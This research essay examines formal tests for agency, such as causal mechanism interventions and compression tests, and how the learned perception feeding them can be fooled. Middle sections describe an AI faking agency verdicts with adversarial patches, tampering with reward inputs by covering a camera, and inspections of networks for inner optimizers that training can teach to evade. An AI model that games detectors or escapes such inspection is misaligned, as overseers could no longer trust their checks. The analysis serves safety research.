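# Formal tests for agency and the weaknesses of the learned perception they rely on

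## Background: agency tests, learned perception and optimizers

An agency test takes a description of a system and returns whether the system contains an agent, roughly something that steers outcomes toward a goal. Some tests also return the agent's goal. Philosophers have long argued over what separates a robot from a thermostat, or a thermostat from a rock rolling down a hill, and several groups of researchers now try to settle such cases formally. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first formal causal definition, under which an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Newer proposals include *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) and *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), which concentrates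 on how a system starts its own actions.

A formal test for agency works on variables, such as the position of an animal or the location of its food. When the data come from a camera, a trained neural network usually estimates the values of these variables. A system that benefits from a particular verdict can therefore try to manipulate the network instead of exploiting the definition of agency. It is an open question how much protection the formal definition still gives in that case, compared with a network that learned to recognise agents from examples.

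### One box, two detectors

If a camera is pointed at a box in which something mouse-like is moving, the thing may be a mouse, a clockwork toy, a scrap of fur pulled by a magnet under the floor, or a film of a mouse playing on a small screen. A detector connected to the camera has to determine whether it is an agent, and perhaps whether the agent is content.

Laboratories already run something close to the contentment half of this. Seicol, Valles-Jane and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Guided Video Analysis Identifies Sound-Evoked Pain-Related Behaviors*, filmed mice in clear chambers measuring 9 by 5 by 5 centimetres with one consumer camera. A trained network placed 13 markers on each mouse's face, and fixed formulas turned the markers into measures such as the ratio of the eye's height to its width. The researchers derived a pain threshold from these measures in mice injected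 with a substance that causes migraine. Anyone could now build a crude detector that reports contentment whenever a mouse stays well below such a threshold.

There are two ways to build the detector for agency. One is an end-to-end classifier, a model that maps raw measurements directly to a verdict. People label many clips "agent" or "no agent", and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. *DeepEthogram, a machine learning pipeline for supervised behavior classification from raw pixels* (Bohnslav, Wimalasena and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to mouse and fly behaviours such as grooming. Researchers mark the frames in which a behaviour occurs, and the software then labels new video with above 90% accuracy on single frames. Its component networks are trained one after another, but nobody writes down a definition of grooming at any stage. The networks learn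 whatever regularities in the pixels separate the labelled frames.

The other design divides the work. Learned perception, a trained model, turns the video into values of variables, and a formal layer applies a fixed definition to those values. As a formula,

verdict = T(φ(x)),

where x is the raw measurement, φ the learned perception and T the formal test. The intermediate result φ(x) is the variable layer, and it is all that T ever receives.

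Gabriel, Zeidler and colleagues built a detector of this kind for freezing, the motionless posture of a frightened rodent (*BehaviorDEPOT is a simple, flexible tool for automated behavioral detection*, 2022). A trained network tracks points on the animal's body, and a hand-written rule reports freezing when the speed of the back and the turning rate of the head both stay below set limits for long enough. In a medical example, *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information* (2026), a neural network estimates from a camera image whether a face shows palsy, and a logic program combines that estimate with the user's symptoms to reason about stroke. Replacing the freezing rule with a causal test for agency produces a formal agency detector.

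The freezing rule is not quite a pure case of T because its thresholds carry some information from labelled examples. Gabriel and colleagues developed it against 27,000 video frames that an expert had annotated. A causal definition of agency is appealing largely because it includes no threshold for what an agent looks like.

### Causal models and interventions

The causal definition relies on structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and random noise. The box can be modeled with three variables: D, the direction in which the mouse runs; X, the square where it ends up; and U, whether it gets the cheese. If the floor is icy, X = f(D, noise), where the noise represents slips, and U = g(X, noise), where the noise represents the cheese's random location.

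An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside. Writing do(X = left) means replacing the equation for X with the constant "left". In the laboratory, this corresponds to picking up the mouse and putting it in the left square. U may change, because it depends on X, but the direction the mouse had chosen to run does not. Observation is different because a mouse that somebody only sees in the left square probably ran left. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different one instead of a constant, for instance by spreading sand on the ice so that the mouse slips less often. The causal definition needs soft interventions because it depends on whether the mouse's way of choosing changes when the consequences of its choices change.

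Kenton and colleagues state explicitly that a causal model presupposes a procedure for measuring and setting each of its variables. In a detector that runs on video, φ provides the measurements. Someone must also have decided beforehand which variables to measure and where to draw the boundary between the mouse and the box. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every verdict on agency is relative to such choices.

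### Adversarial examples and Goodhart's law

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained network gets it wrong. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard definition. For an input x whose correct class is c\*, the attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies two conditions:

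- the class to which the network gives the highest probability on x + δ differs from c\*;
- the size of δ, on some agreed measure, is at most ε.

A common limit for images allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which no such δ exists. Researchers can only put an upper bound on it, because a stronger attack than those they tried may exist.

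More than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, neural networks are still far less robust than human vision. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Each small colour image in their main experiment consists of 3,072 numbers. Natural images of any one class vary along roughly 10 to 20 dimensions, but the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that class varied along about 3,060. On this account, nearly every image is very close to one that the network would confidently assign to a given class, such as cats.

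Video classifiers have the same weakness. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) attacked 19 of them on 100 clips from a standard collection of human actions. The most accurate model classified 86.7% of untouched clips correctly and 27.0% after attack, averaged over attack methods. The most robust fell from 80.0% to 40.4%. These averages include some weak attacks; one standard method that repeatedly follows the network's own gradients reduced accuracy across all models to 5.2%. The sample is small, and the attackers had full access to the networks in many of the attacks, but the drops are too large for either fact to explain. The problem also occurs with physical objects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs.

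Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats this wording. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) tells the story of a Soviet nail factory that was told to make as many nails as possible and produced tiny, useless ones. The planners then rewarded total weight instead, and the factory made lumps of steel.

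How bad the effect gets depends on the errors in the measure. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, optimizing a proxy keeps helping as long as extreme values of the true goal are more likely than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm. Adversarial examples are large errors that a search can find on demand, however rare they are among ordinary clips. A detector may therefore be right about every mouse that happens to pass its camera and still fail when something searches for inputs it gets wrong.

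### Why an optimizer would act on the verdict

When a reward or penalty depends on a detector's verdict, an optimizer searches for cases the detector gets wrong. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers an AI whose motives include wanting people, and perhaps animals, to feel more pleasure. He fears that this motive on its own might lead the AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter that exists only to be in bliss. If such a motive relies on a detector, the AI gains from every box labeled "contented agent", and the easiest way to get many of those labels may not involve real animals.

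Penalising detected agency creates pressure in the other direction. Wentworth hopes that exact definitions of optimizers and goals would let people inspect a trained AI for an "inner optimizer", an agent inside the network with a goal its makers did not intend. Here x is a record of the network's internal activity instead of a video, and φ is whatever turns that activity into variables. If a developer discards every network in which the inspection finds an agent, this favours networks without agents and, equally, networks whose agents the inspection misses.

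Nobody in this second story has to intend a deception. An adversarial optimizer is any process that searches for inputs or states of the world that produce a chosen verdict, whether or not the verdict is true. A training procedure qualifies if its score includes the inspection result. For an AI that plans its own actions, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says that the AI has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. Covering a camera lens, for example, can meet both conditions.

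### Attacking the definition and attacking the variables

Suppose an AI runs the box and collects reward for as long as the verdict is "agent". It might build a wheeled lump with a small controller that learns, over repeated trials, to steer it toward where the cheese usually is. If someone moved the cheese, the lump would learn to roll the other way. Learned perception registers all this correctly and the formal layer applies its definition correctly, so the lump passes, which would not satisfy anyone who wanted mice in the box. This attack exploits the definition, and Kenton and colleagues' borderline cases suggest how much room there is for such attacks. By their account, a thermostat counts as an agent if one includes the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if the heater had cooled the room instead of warming it.

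The AI might instead attack the variables. It could leave a clockwork toy in the box and stick a patterned patch on the wall that makes the tracking network report movements the toy never made. The reported movements would adapt to the cheese, even though the toy itself does not.

Both attacks leave the same entry in the log, a verdict of "agent" with no agent of the kind anyone wanted. To tell them apart, write z for the true values of the variables:

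| | What perception reports | Verdict on the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the definition | φ(x) = z | T(z) = agent, but not what people meant |
| Attack on the variables | φ(x) ≠ z | T(z) = no agent, although T(φ(x)) = agent |

A better definition would solve the problem of the wheeled lump, but it can't correct the false values in the case of the patch on the wall. The patch is therefore the harder test of whether a formal layer is worth having.

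Research on reward in AI systems draws a similar line. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs, and both from "gaming", where the system exploits a badly specified function without tampering with anything. Tampering with the inputs corresponds to an attack on the variables. However, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) lists a learned reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a possible source of *gaming*. The two classifications differ because a learned model that maps pixels to reward both interprets the scene and sets the standard for judging it. An end-to-end classifier of agents also combines these two roles. When a patch changes its output, there is no variable layer to compare with z, and so no obvious way to tell whether the error lies in the network's perception of the scene or in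 its criterion for agency.

### The hoped-for advantage and the objection to it

An end-to-end classifier trained on clips of agents that had fur and whiskers and moved in sudden starts may come to rely on any of these cues. An attacker can then fool it by supplying the cue without the agent. The hope is that a formal layer avoids this weakness, because it has learned nothing about agents from examples and so contains no surface cues to exploit.

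Wentworth has a broader version of this hope, that agency and its components have "True Names", meaning formulations that hold up under intense pressure, such as a clever adversary's attempts to get around them. For example, suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, an adversary can still recover information using more complicated statistics. If they instead ensure zero mutual information, which rules out statistical dependence of any kind, the adversary learns nothing from the leak however hard he tries. Byrnes guesses that agency and related notions have no True Name, or none that helps with the alignment problem he is working on.

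A different objection accepts the definition but concerns φ. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) study systems with the same composition, in which a neural network extracts concepts from an image and a fixed symbolic program reasons about them. They argue that the interface between network and program gives an attacker an additional target, although people often assume such systems are robust by design. A system can satisfy every rule in its program while relying on wrong concepts, a fault known as a reasoning shortcut. The same objection applies to Wentworth's radio example. Zero mutual information is a property of the signal, so an engineer who checks for it with a faulty receiver has a guarantee about something other than the signal.

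A defender of the formal layer can reply that fooling an end-to-end classifier only takes pushing one score over a threshold, while fooling T(φ(x)) also takes false values that together fit the pattern the definition requires. For a causal definition, those values must form a consistent false history in which the supposed mouse responds to changes in its world. Whether this is much harder depends on which false values an attacker can make φ produce and how many of them T accepts.

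## What a causal agency test needs as input

To get a false verdict of "agent", an attacker has to supply the inputs that the formal layer requires. The causal test that Kenton and colleagues propose requires the results of experiments, not just a record of what happened in the box. Some of these experiments must change the conditions under which the suspected agent makes its choices.

### Policies and other mechanisms

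The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent produces its outputs for reasons. For example, a firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If the firm knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would adapt its policy (the rule it uses to choose) and charge a different price. The causal definition requires any agent to adapt its policy in this way.

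Checking this means changing some rules and watching whether others change in response, but in an ordinary structural causal model the rules are equations and not variables. Kenton and colleagues keep the ordinary variables, which they call object-level variables, and give each one a mechanism variable. This stands for the rule by which the object-level variable responds to its causes. In the mouse's box the pairs are:

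| Object-level variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| D, the direction the mouse chooses | D̃, the mouse's policy |
| X, the square where it ends up | X̃, how slippery the ice is |
| U, whether it gets the cheese | Ũ, how often the cheese is on each side |

Causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing one does not change the others. For instance, the law relating air temperature to altitude stays the same in a country with more mountains. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because it does not hold for agents. The mouse's policy depends on the ice and on the habits of whoever puts out the cheese.

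The mouse's policy is harder to observe than its position. The researchers suggest imagining that the mouse enters the box repeatedly and learns only from earlier rounds. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the ice or the placement of the cheese in every round, which gives the mouse time to learn about the change. To measure the mouse's policy, she waits until its learning has settled and then records many rounds (strictly, infinitely many). To intervene on an object-level variable, she makes a change in only one round after that point, so the mouse can't adapt to it.

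### The mouse on the ice

In Kenton and colleagues' example, the box has three squares in a row and the mouse starts in the middle. It lands where it chose to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways: it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or it slips to the left and the cheese is there. Its chance of success is

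pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

Now the experimenter changes q to 0.1 and leaves it there. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and choosing left with probability 0.70. Once the mouse learns about the change, it switches to the left, so its policy D̃ has responded to Ũ.

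The policy also changes with the ice. If q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, the mouse slips three times out of four, and choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30. The best policy is then to choose left, away from the square where the cheese usually is.

Some changes to p or q don't alter the mouse's choice. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, choosing right still succeeds with probability 0.55, so the mouse has no reason to switch. An experimenter who tested only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the cheese. Choosing right is better whenever p and q are both above one half or both below it, so an informative experiment has to move one of them across that threshold.

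### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm turns such experiments into a graph using leave-one-out causal discovery. For every ordered pair of variables, W and V, the experimenter fixes all the other variables by intervention, sets W to different values, and checks whether the probabilities of V's values change. If they change under any setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V.

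The mouse model has six variables, counting mechanisms, and therefore 30 ordered pairs. Seven of them produce an arrow:

- D → X and X → U, because the chosen direction affects where the mouse lands, and where it lands affects whether it gets the cheese;
- D̃ → D, X̃ → X and Ũ → U, because each mechanism governs its own variable;
- X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, because the mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the placement of the cheese.

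There is no arrow D → U because, when the experimenter holds the mouse's position fixed, the direction it tried to run doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese.

The arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃ are the evidence of agency. They run from the later stages of a round back to the choice, even though the choice comes before the cheese. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Scott Garrabrant's earlier proposal that agents are ways for the future to influence the past.

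### Terminal edges

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because slipping affects its chances of getting cheese. The algorithm separates these two kinds of response by cutting causal links. To cut the link from X to U, for example, the experimenter changes the rule for U so that U no longer depends on X. She does this in every round so that the mouse can learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues call this a structural mechanism intervention.

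An arrow W̃ → Ṽ between two mechanisms is a *terminal edge* if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has removed W's effects on its children, the variables that W directly affects.
2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ once the experimenter has removed V's effects on its own children.

If W still matters after its effects are removed, it matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something it causes. If V's rule stops responding once V's effects are removed, V was responding for the sake of those effects.

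The arrow Ũ → D̃ meets both conditions. U has no children in the model, so there are no effects to cut, and the mouse's policy still responds to where the cheese is placed. To remove D's effects, the experimenter can carry the mouse to a square chosen by coin toss, whichever way it ran. The mouse then gains nothing by choosing one direction over the other, so its policy stops following the cheese.

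The arrow X̃ → D̃ fails because the mouse's policy stops responding to the ice when the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. Slipping then no longer affects the mouse's chance of getting cheese. This shows that position mattered to the mouse only as a way to get cheese.

The test needs to remove the effects of V to show whether a system adapts because of what its actions achieve. Suppose a clockwork toy replaces the mouse and the cheese sits on a strong magnet. Over many rounds, the magnet bends the toy's steering rod toward the side where the cheese usually is. The toy's rule for turning now responds to Ũ, as the mouse's policy did. But the rod would keep bending even if someone carried the toy to a random square after every run. The toy's steering changes regardless of what it achieves, so the edge isn't terminal.

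### Reading off decisions and utilities

A second algorithm converts the labelled graph into a list of agents and their goals. For every terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, it marks V as a decision and W as a utility, something the agent wants for its own sake. The remaining object-level variables are chance variables. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, Ũ → D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable.

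If there are several decisions and utilities, the algorithm assigns the ones linked by terminal edges to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues apply this to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. They find two agents, an actor whose utility is the critic's score for the action it chose and a critic whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system doesn't try to influence its reward.

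### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

A rock in a pipe may happen to be exactly the right size to block the flow of water. Someone who measured only the flow might suspect that a plumber had put it there. Kenton and colleagues' test involves widening the pipe. The flow then increases, but the rock stays the same size, so no arrow leads from the pipe's mechanism to the rock's. There is therefore no terminal edge, and the rock's size is not a decision.

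A thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that designed it. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall won't adapt. It will keep switching the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. A policy frozen after training will not usually adapt if the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They concede that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it correctly reflects where simple agents get much of their goal-directedness.

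A detector that only watches a thermostat through a camera lacks an input this experiment needs, because the camera does not record how the thermostat was designed. To run the experiment properly, someone would have to tell the designers that heaters now cool rooms and see what they build.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms, run one after the other, recover the true decisions, utilities and agents of any system that meets five assumptions:

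1. The decisions and utilities fall into separate connected groups, one for each agent, and every group contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. Every agent chooses the best available policy, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
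5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule that relates it to its causes.

Systems that violate the requirement of separate groups are easy to find. In an "assistance game", a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. Because both have the same utility, the algorithm merges them into a single agent. It also misses an agent whose decision affects its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

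A mouse is unlikely to optimize perfectly, but Kenton and colleagues also have a weaker result that assumes less. The algorithm will find a decision as long as the model includes the utility, or something on the path to it, and the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions, however, the algorithm may also report decisions that aren't there.

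The assumption that any variable can follow any rule also applies to the mouse's own choices, so an experimenter would need to be able to give the mouse an arbitrary policy, such as always running left. For a software agent, this can be as simple as overwriting a file, but it is unclear what would count as giving a live mouse such a policy.

The theorem also relies on procedures for measuring and setting variables, which every causal model presupposes but which aren't among the numbered assumptions. Here the procedures have to cover the mechanisms as well, so even the small mouse model needs six for measuring and six for setting. A camera that records only where the mouse ends up doesn't measure D, the direction it chose, because on a quarter of the rounds the mouse runs one way and slides the other. Someone also has to measure the experimental conditions, such as which side the cheese was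 on.

The theorem's guarantee about T therefore holds only if T has received correct interventional data. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing the variables, but no procedure.

Critics have questioned whether mechanism variables are well defined. A reader who responded to an online summary by Kenton and colleagues argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and people know about it only through the variable it governs. The reader also pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event, which makes it hard to separate what happens within a round from the rules that hold across rounds. The objection about intervention is stronger for a person's preferences, or anything else that nobody can set from outside, than for the mouse, where an experimenter can put sand on the ice or move the cheese.

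MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on *Discovering Agents*, make a related criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They show that one can draw essentially the same mouse model with or without labelling any variable as a mechanism, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the labelled version. They also describe the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical.

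### Tests that rely on prediction

Other tests avoid mechanism variables by asking how well a goal predicts what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a sequence of actions. A "device" explanation gives a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". An "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. If the two kinds are equally likely in advance, the probability that the system is an agent is

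M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent explanations together assign to the observed actions, and M_d the probability that the device explanations assign to them. People often call this a compression test, because an explanation that predicts a sequence well can also be used to write it down more briefly.

On this approach a stone is a device, because its path is easier to predict with Newtonian physics than by assuming that it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

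Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. In the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent explanations by a factor of more than 900. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the test strongly favoured the device explanations. The triangle still counted as an agent when it moved inefficiently, taking 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.

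The experimenter could choose the triangle's moves by hand, which illustrates a weakness that Kenton and colleagues identify. The test uses only the system's actual behaviour, so an accidentally optimal system can pass as an agent. A clockwork toy pointed by chance at the magenta balloon would score as well as a mouse that wanted to get there. Kenton and colleagues add that the test works poorly on very simple choices. If a system only goes left or right once, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to shorten it.

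MacDermott and colleagues' own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is also based on prediction. The analyst picks a variable that may be a decision and another that may be its target. She then models agents that pursue the target with varying competence and otherwise act as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

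In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and the mouse can see it. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability for the mouse's choices is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. One that always ran away from it would get the same score, because the measure counts consistent avoidance as equally goal-directed.

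MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell close to zero as they made the policy more random, including when the algorithm had to find a goal that fitted the behaviour. The measure doesn't need a full causal model, but passive observation isn't enough, because the analyst must be able to run various policies in the environment and record what happens.

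Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question whether anyone can specify the target objectively. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just not to be hungry. These goals would lead to the same behaviour in a simple box but different behaviour in a grocery store. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a "cheese-craving stone", which can't move, so no other behaviour available to it would serve its goal better. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with this case by proving that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Choosing between similar goals seems a more serious problem, because nobody can apply the formula until someone has named a target or a set of candidates.

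*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how fully a system uses the abilities it has. A language model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still get full marks for goal-directedness if it builds as tall a tower as its measuring ability allows. This separates goal-directedness from ability, which some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples conflate. The evaluator has to supply a task, a way of scoring it and a separate estimate of each relevant ability. A score above 1 means the evaluator misjudged the abilities.

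### Markov blankets and changing rules

The tests so far take the boundary of the suspected agent as given. Research on Markov blankets tries to find it. A Markov blanket is a set of variables B that separates the inside of a thing, Z, from its surroundings, S. Once one knows the state of B, knowing S reveals nothing further about Z:

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

For a mouse, B might be its senses and muscles, because everything that passes between its brain and the box has to go through them.

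Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, observe that most of the literature assumes a Markov blanket exists and specifies its location in advance. Their algorithm instead takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element as part of an object's inside, its boundary or its environment. The labels can change, so the algorithm can follow an object such as a flame, which keeps exchanging matter with the air. In simple numerical experiments, it correctly labelled the parts of systems including a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a simulated cell.

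A blanket, however, is weak evidence of agency. Beck and Ramstead themselves say that it indicates only a possible way of dividing a system in two. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the idea to a cup, whose blanket is its surface. The cup has as good a boundary as the mouse does. Blanket detection would be more useful as preparation for another test. Beck and Ramstead show how to calculate an object's policy from the statistics of its boundary, provided the boundary can be divided into parts that sense and parts that act. Orseau and colleagues' test needs this kind of division between inputs and outputs.

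Kagan and colleagues look for something closer to Kenton and colleagues' idea of adaptation. They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react to the current input without memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules. Class III systems change their rules through their own activity, which Kagan and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient for agency. They place simple on/off thermostats in Class I and some others in Class II, so none of these is an agent.

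They compare a system's input and output signals to tell the classes apart. In simulations, the relation between the two stayed fixed for a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage, but drifted over time for a modified memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity. The clockwork toy with the bent steering rod shows why such drift is weaker evidence than a terminal edge: a rule can change with experience for reasons unrelated to what it achieves.

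The tests differ most in what somebody has to provide before they can start:

| Test | What it needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Object-level variables, a mechanism for each, and the results of interventions on all of them | A modeller chooses the variables; an experimenter measures and sets them |
| Orseau and colleagues | The system's inputs and outputs at each step, a model of its environment, and possible goals | An observer who has already identified the system |
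| MacDermott and colleagues | Candidate decisions and targets, and an environment in which to run other policies | An analyst with access to the environment |
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | A task, a score and the system's relevant abilities | The evaluator who designs the task |
| Beck and Ramstead | Measurements of many small elements over time | The user; the algorithm then finds the boundary |
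| Kagan and colleagues | An input signal and an output signal | An experimenter who decides what counts as each |

The less demanding tests are easier to run, but an attacker also has less to fake. A single well-chosen path across a grid can satisfy Orseau and colleagues' test. Kenton and colleagues' test requires the path to change in the right way when the cheese moves, and to stop changing when the choice no longer matters.

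### Raw sensor data

None of the works discussed here applies a formal agency test to raw sensor recordings such as video or sound. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues used grid worlds, where every position is already recorded in the program. Kagan and colleagues simulated their signals. Kenton and colleagues used examples whose causal structure they already knew, and suggested that their algorithms would be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. The cup example used a cross-section that someone had already divided into a network of nodes.

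MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to the internal states of neural networks, which would bring it closer to raw data, but they have not yet done so. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one attempt to detect goals from such states, in which Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish networks that had learned from sparse feedback from those that had learned from dense feedback, on the theory that sparse feedback produces more goal-directed systems. These classifiers learned from labelled examples and have no formal layer.

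## How the verdict depends on the choice of variables

Applying an agency test to a recording requires first choosing which variables to extract from it. Two modellers who choose different variables can reach different verdicts, even if both measure everything correctly and run the same test.

### Leaving variables out

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision, a utility or a chance variable depends on the other variables in the model. For example, in the full model of the mouse on the ice, which includes the mouse's chosen direction (D), its landing square (X) and the cheese (U), the algorithms label D a decision and U a utility.

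Suppose a modeller leaves out U. The mouse still changes its policy when the ice changes, but X now has no children. The experimenter can no longer cut the link from X to U, which was how the experiment showed that position was only a means to cheese. The algorithms therefore label X a utility, as if the mouse wanted to be in a particular square for its own sake.

Leaving out D produces a different error. The mechanism of X is then how often the mouse ends up on each side. When the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse lands there 75% of the time. When the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse lands on the right only 25% of the time. The landing square seems to respond to the cheese, so the algorithms label it a decision, although a quarter of the landings are slips.

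If the model contains only D, the mouse's policy has no other mechanism to respond to, so the algorithms find no agent.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| D, X and U | D | U |
| D and X | D | X |
| X and U | X | U |
| D only | none | none |

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines which thermometer a workshop builds, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its goal. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that the thermometer is the decision. A modeller who leaves out the reading finds that the designer's goal is to get a particular kind of thermometer built. Kenton and colleagues don't consider any of these descriptions unreasonable. The models don't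 contradict each other, because the meaning of "the mechanism of the thermometer" depends on whether the blueprint is included. If it is, the mechanism is the convention by which the workshop reads blueprints. If it isn't, the mechanism is the overall probability of each kind of thermometer.

The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. The detailed model of the actor-critic system contains two agents, but Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser model with one.

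The algorithms find an agent in three of the four mouse models, so the agent's presence varies less across models than its goal does. But judging whether the mouse is content requires identifying the right goal. A detector built on the model without U would classify the mouse as satisfied whenever it reached the right-hand square, even if there was no cheese there.

### Mechanisms and ordinary variables

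A modeller also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues showed that the algorithms find an agent in the mouse model only when its mechanisms are labelled, and they object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the mouse example, the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse can see. But this position also determines whether moving right earns any cheese, so a modeller could equally well treat it as part of the mechanism behind the outcome.

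Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated rounds offers a partial answer. They consider a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it chose in the first and what it won. Removing the first round's choice and winnings from the model leaves a direct arrow from the machines' payout rule to the program's later policy. On this reading, a mechanism persists from round to round while a learner adapts to it. This makes the label "mechanism" less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round.

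MacDermott and colleagues address this by doing without the label. They define their measure of goal-directedness in ordinary causal Bayesian networks, which are graphs where each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. The analyst adds the utility as a hypothesis instead of looking for it among the variables.

Leaving mechanisms out of a causal diagram can hide a difference between systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that earns reward for the clicks a model of the user predicts. If engineers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and with them the recommender's policy. If they built the user model in another way, it may not. The ordinary causal diagram is the same in both cases, and only a diagram that includes mechanisms distinguishes them. An earlier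 safety analysis had used the ordinary diagram to conclude that the system had no incentive to influence people's opinions.

MacDermott and colleagues say that their score for goal-directedness is "highly dependent" on the choice of variables. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the analyst treats the system's own actions as the target, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would be uninformative. The score may be misleadingly low if the analyst leaves out the real target, and it can change if she replaces a yes-or-no variable with a finer one.

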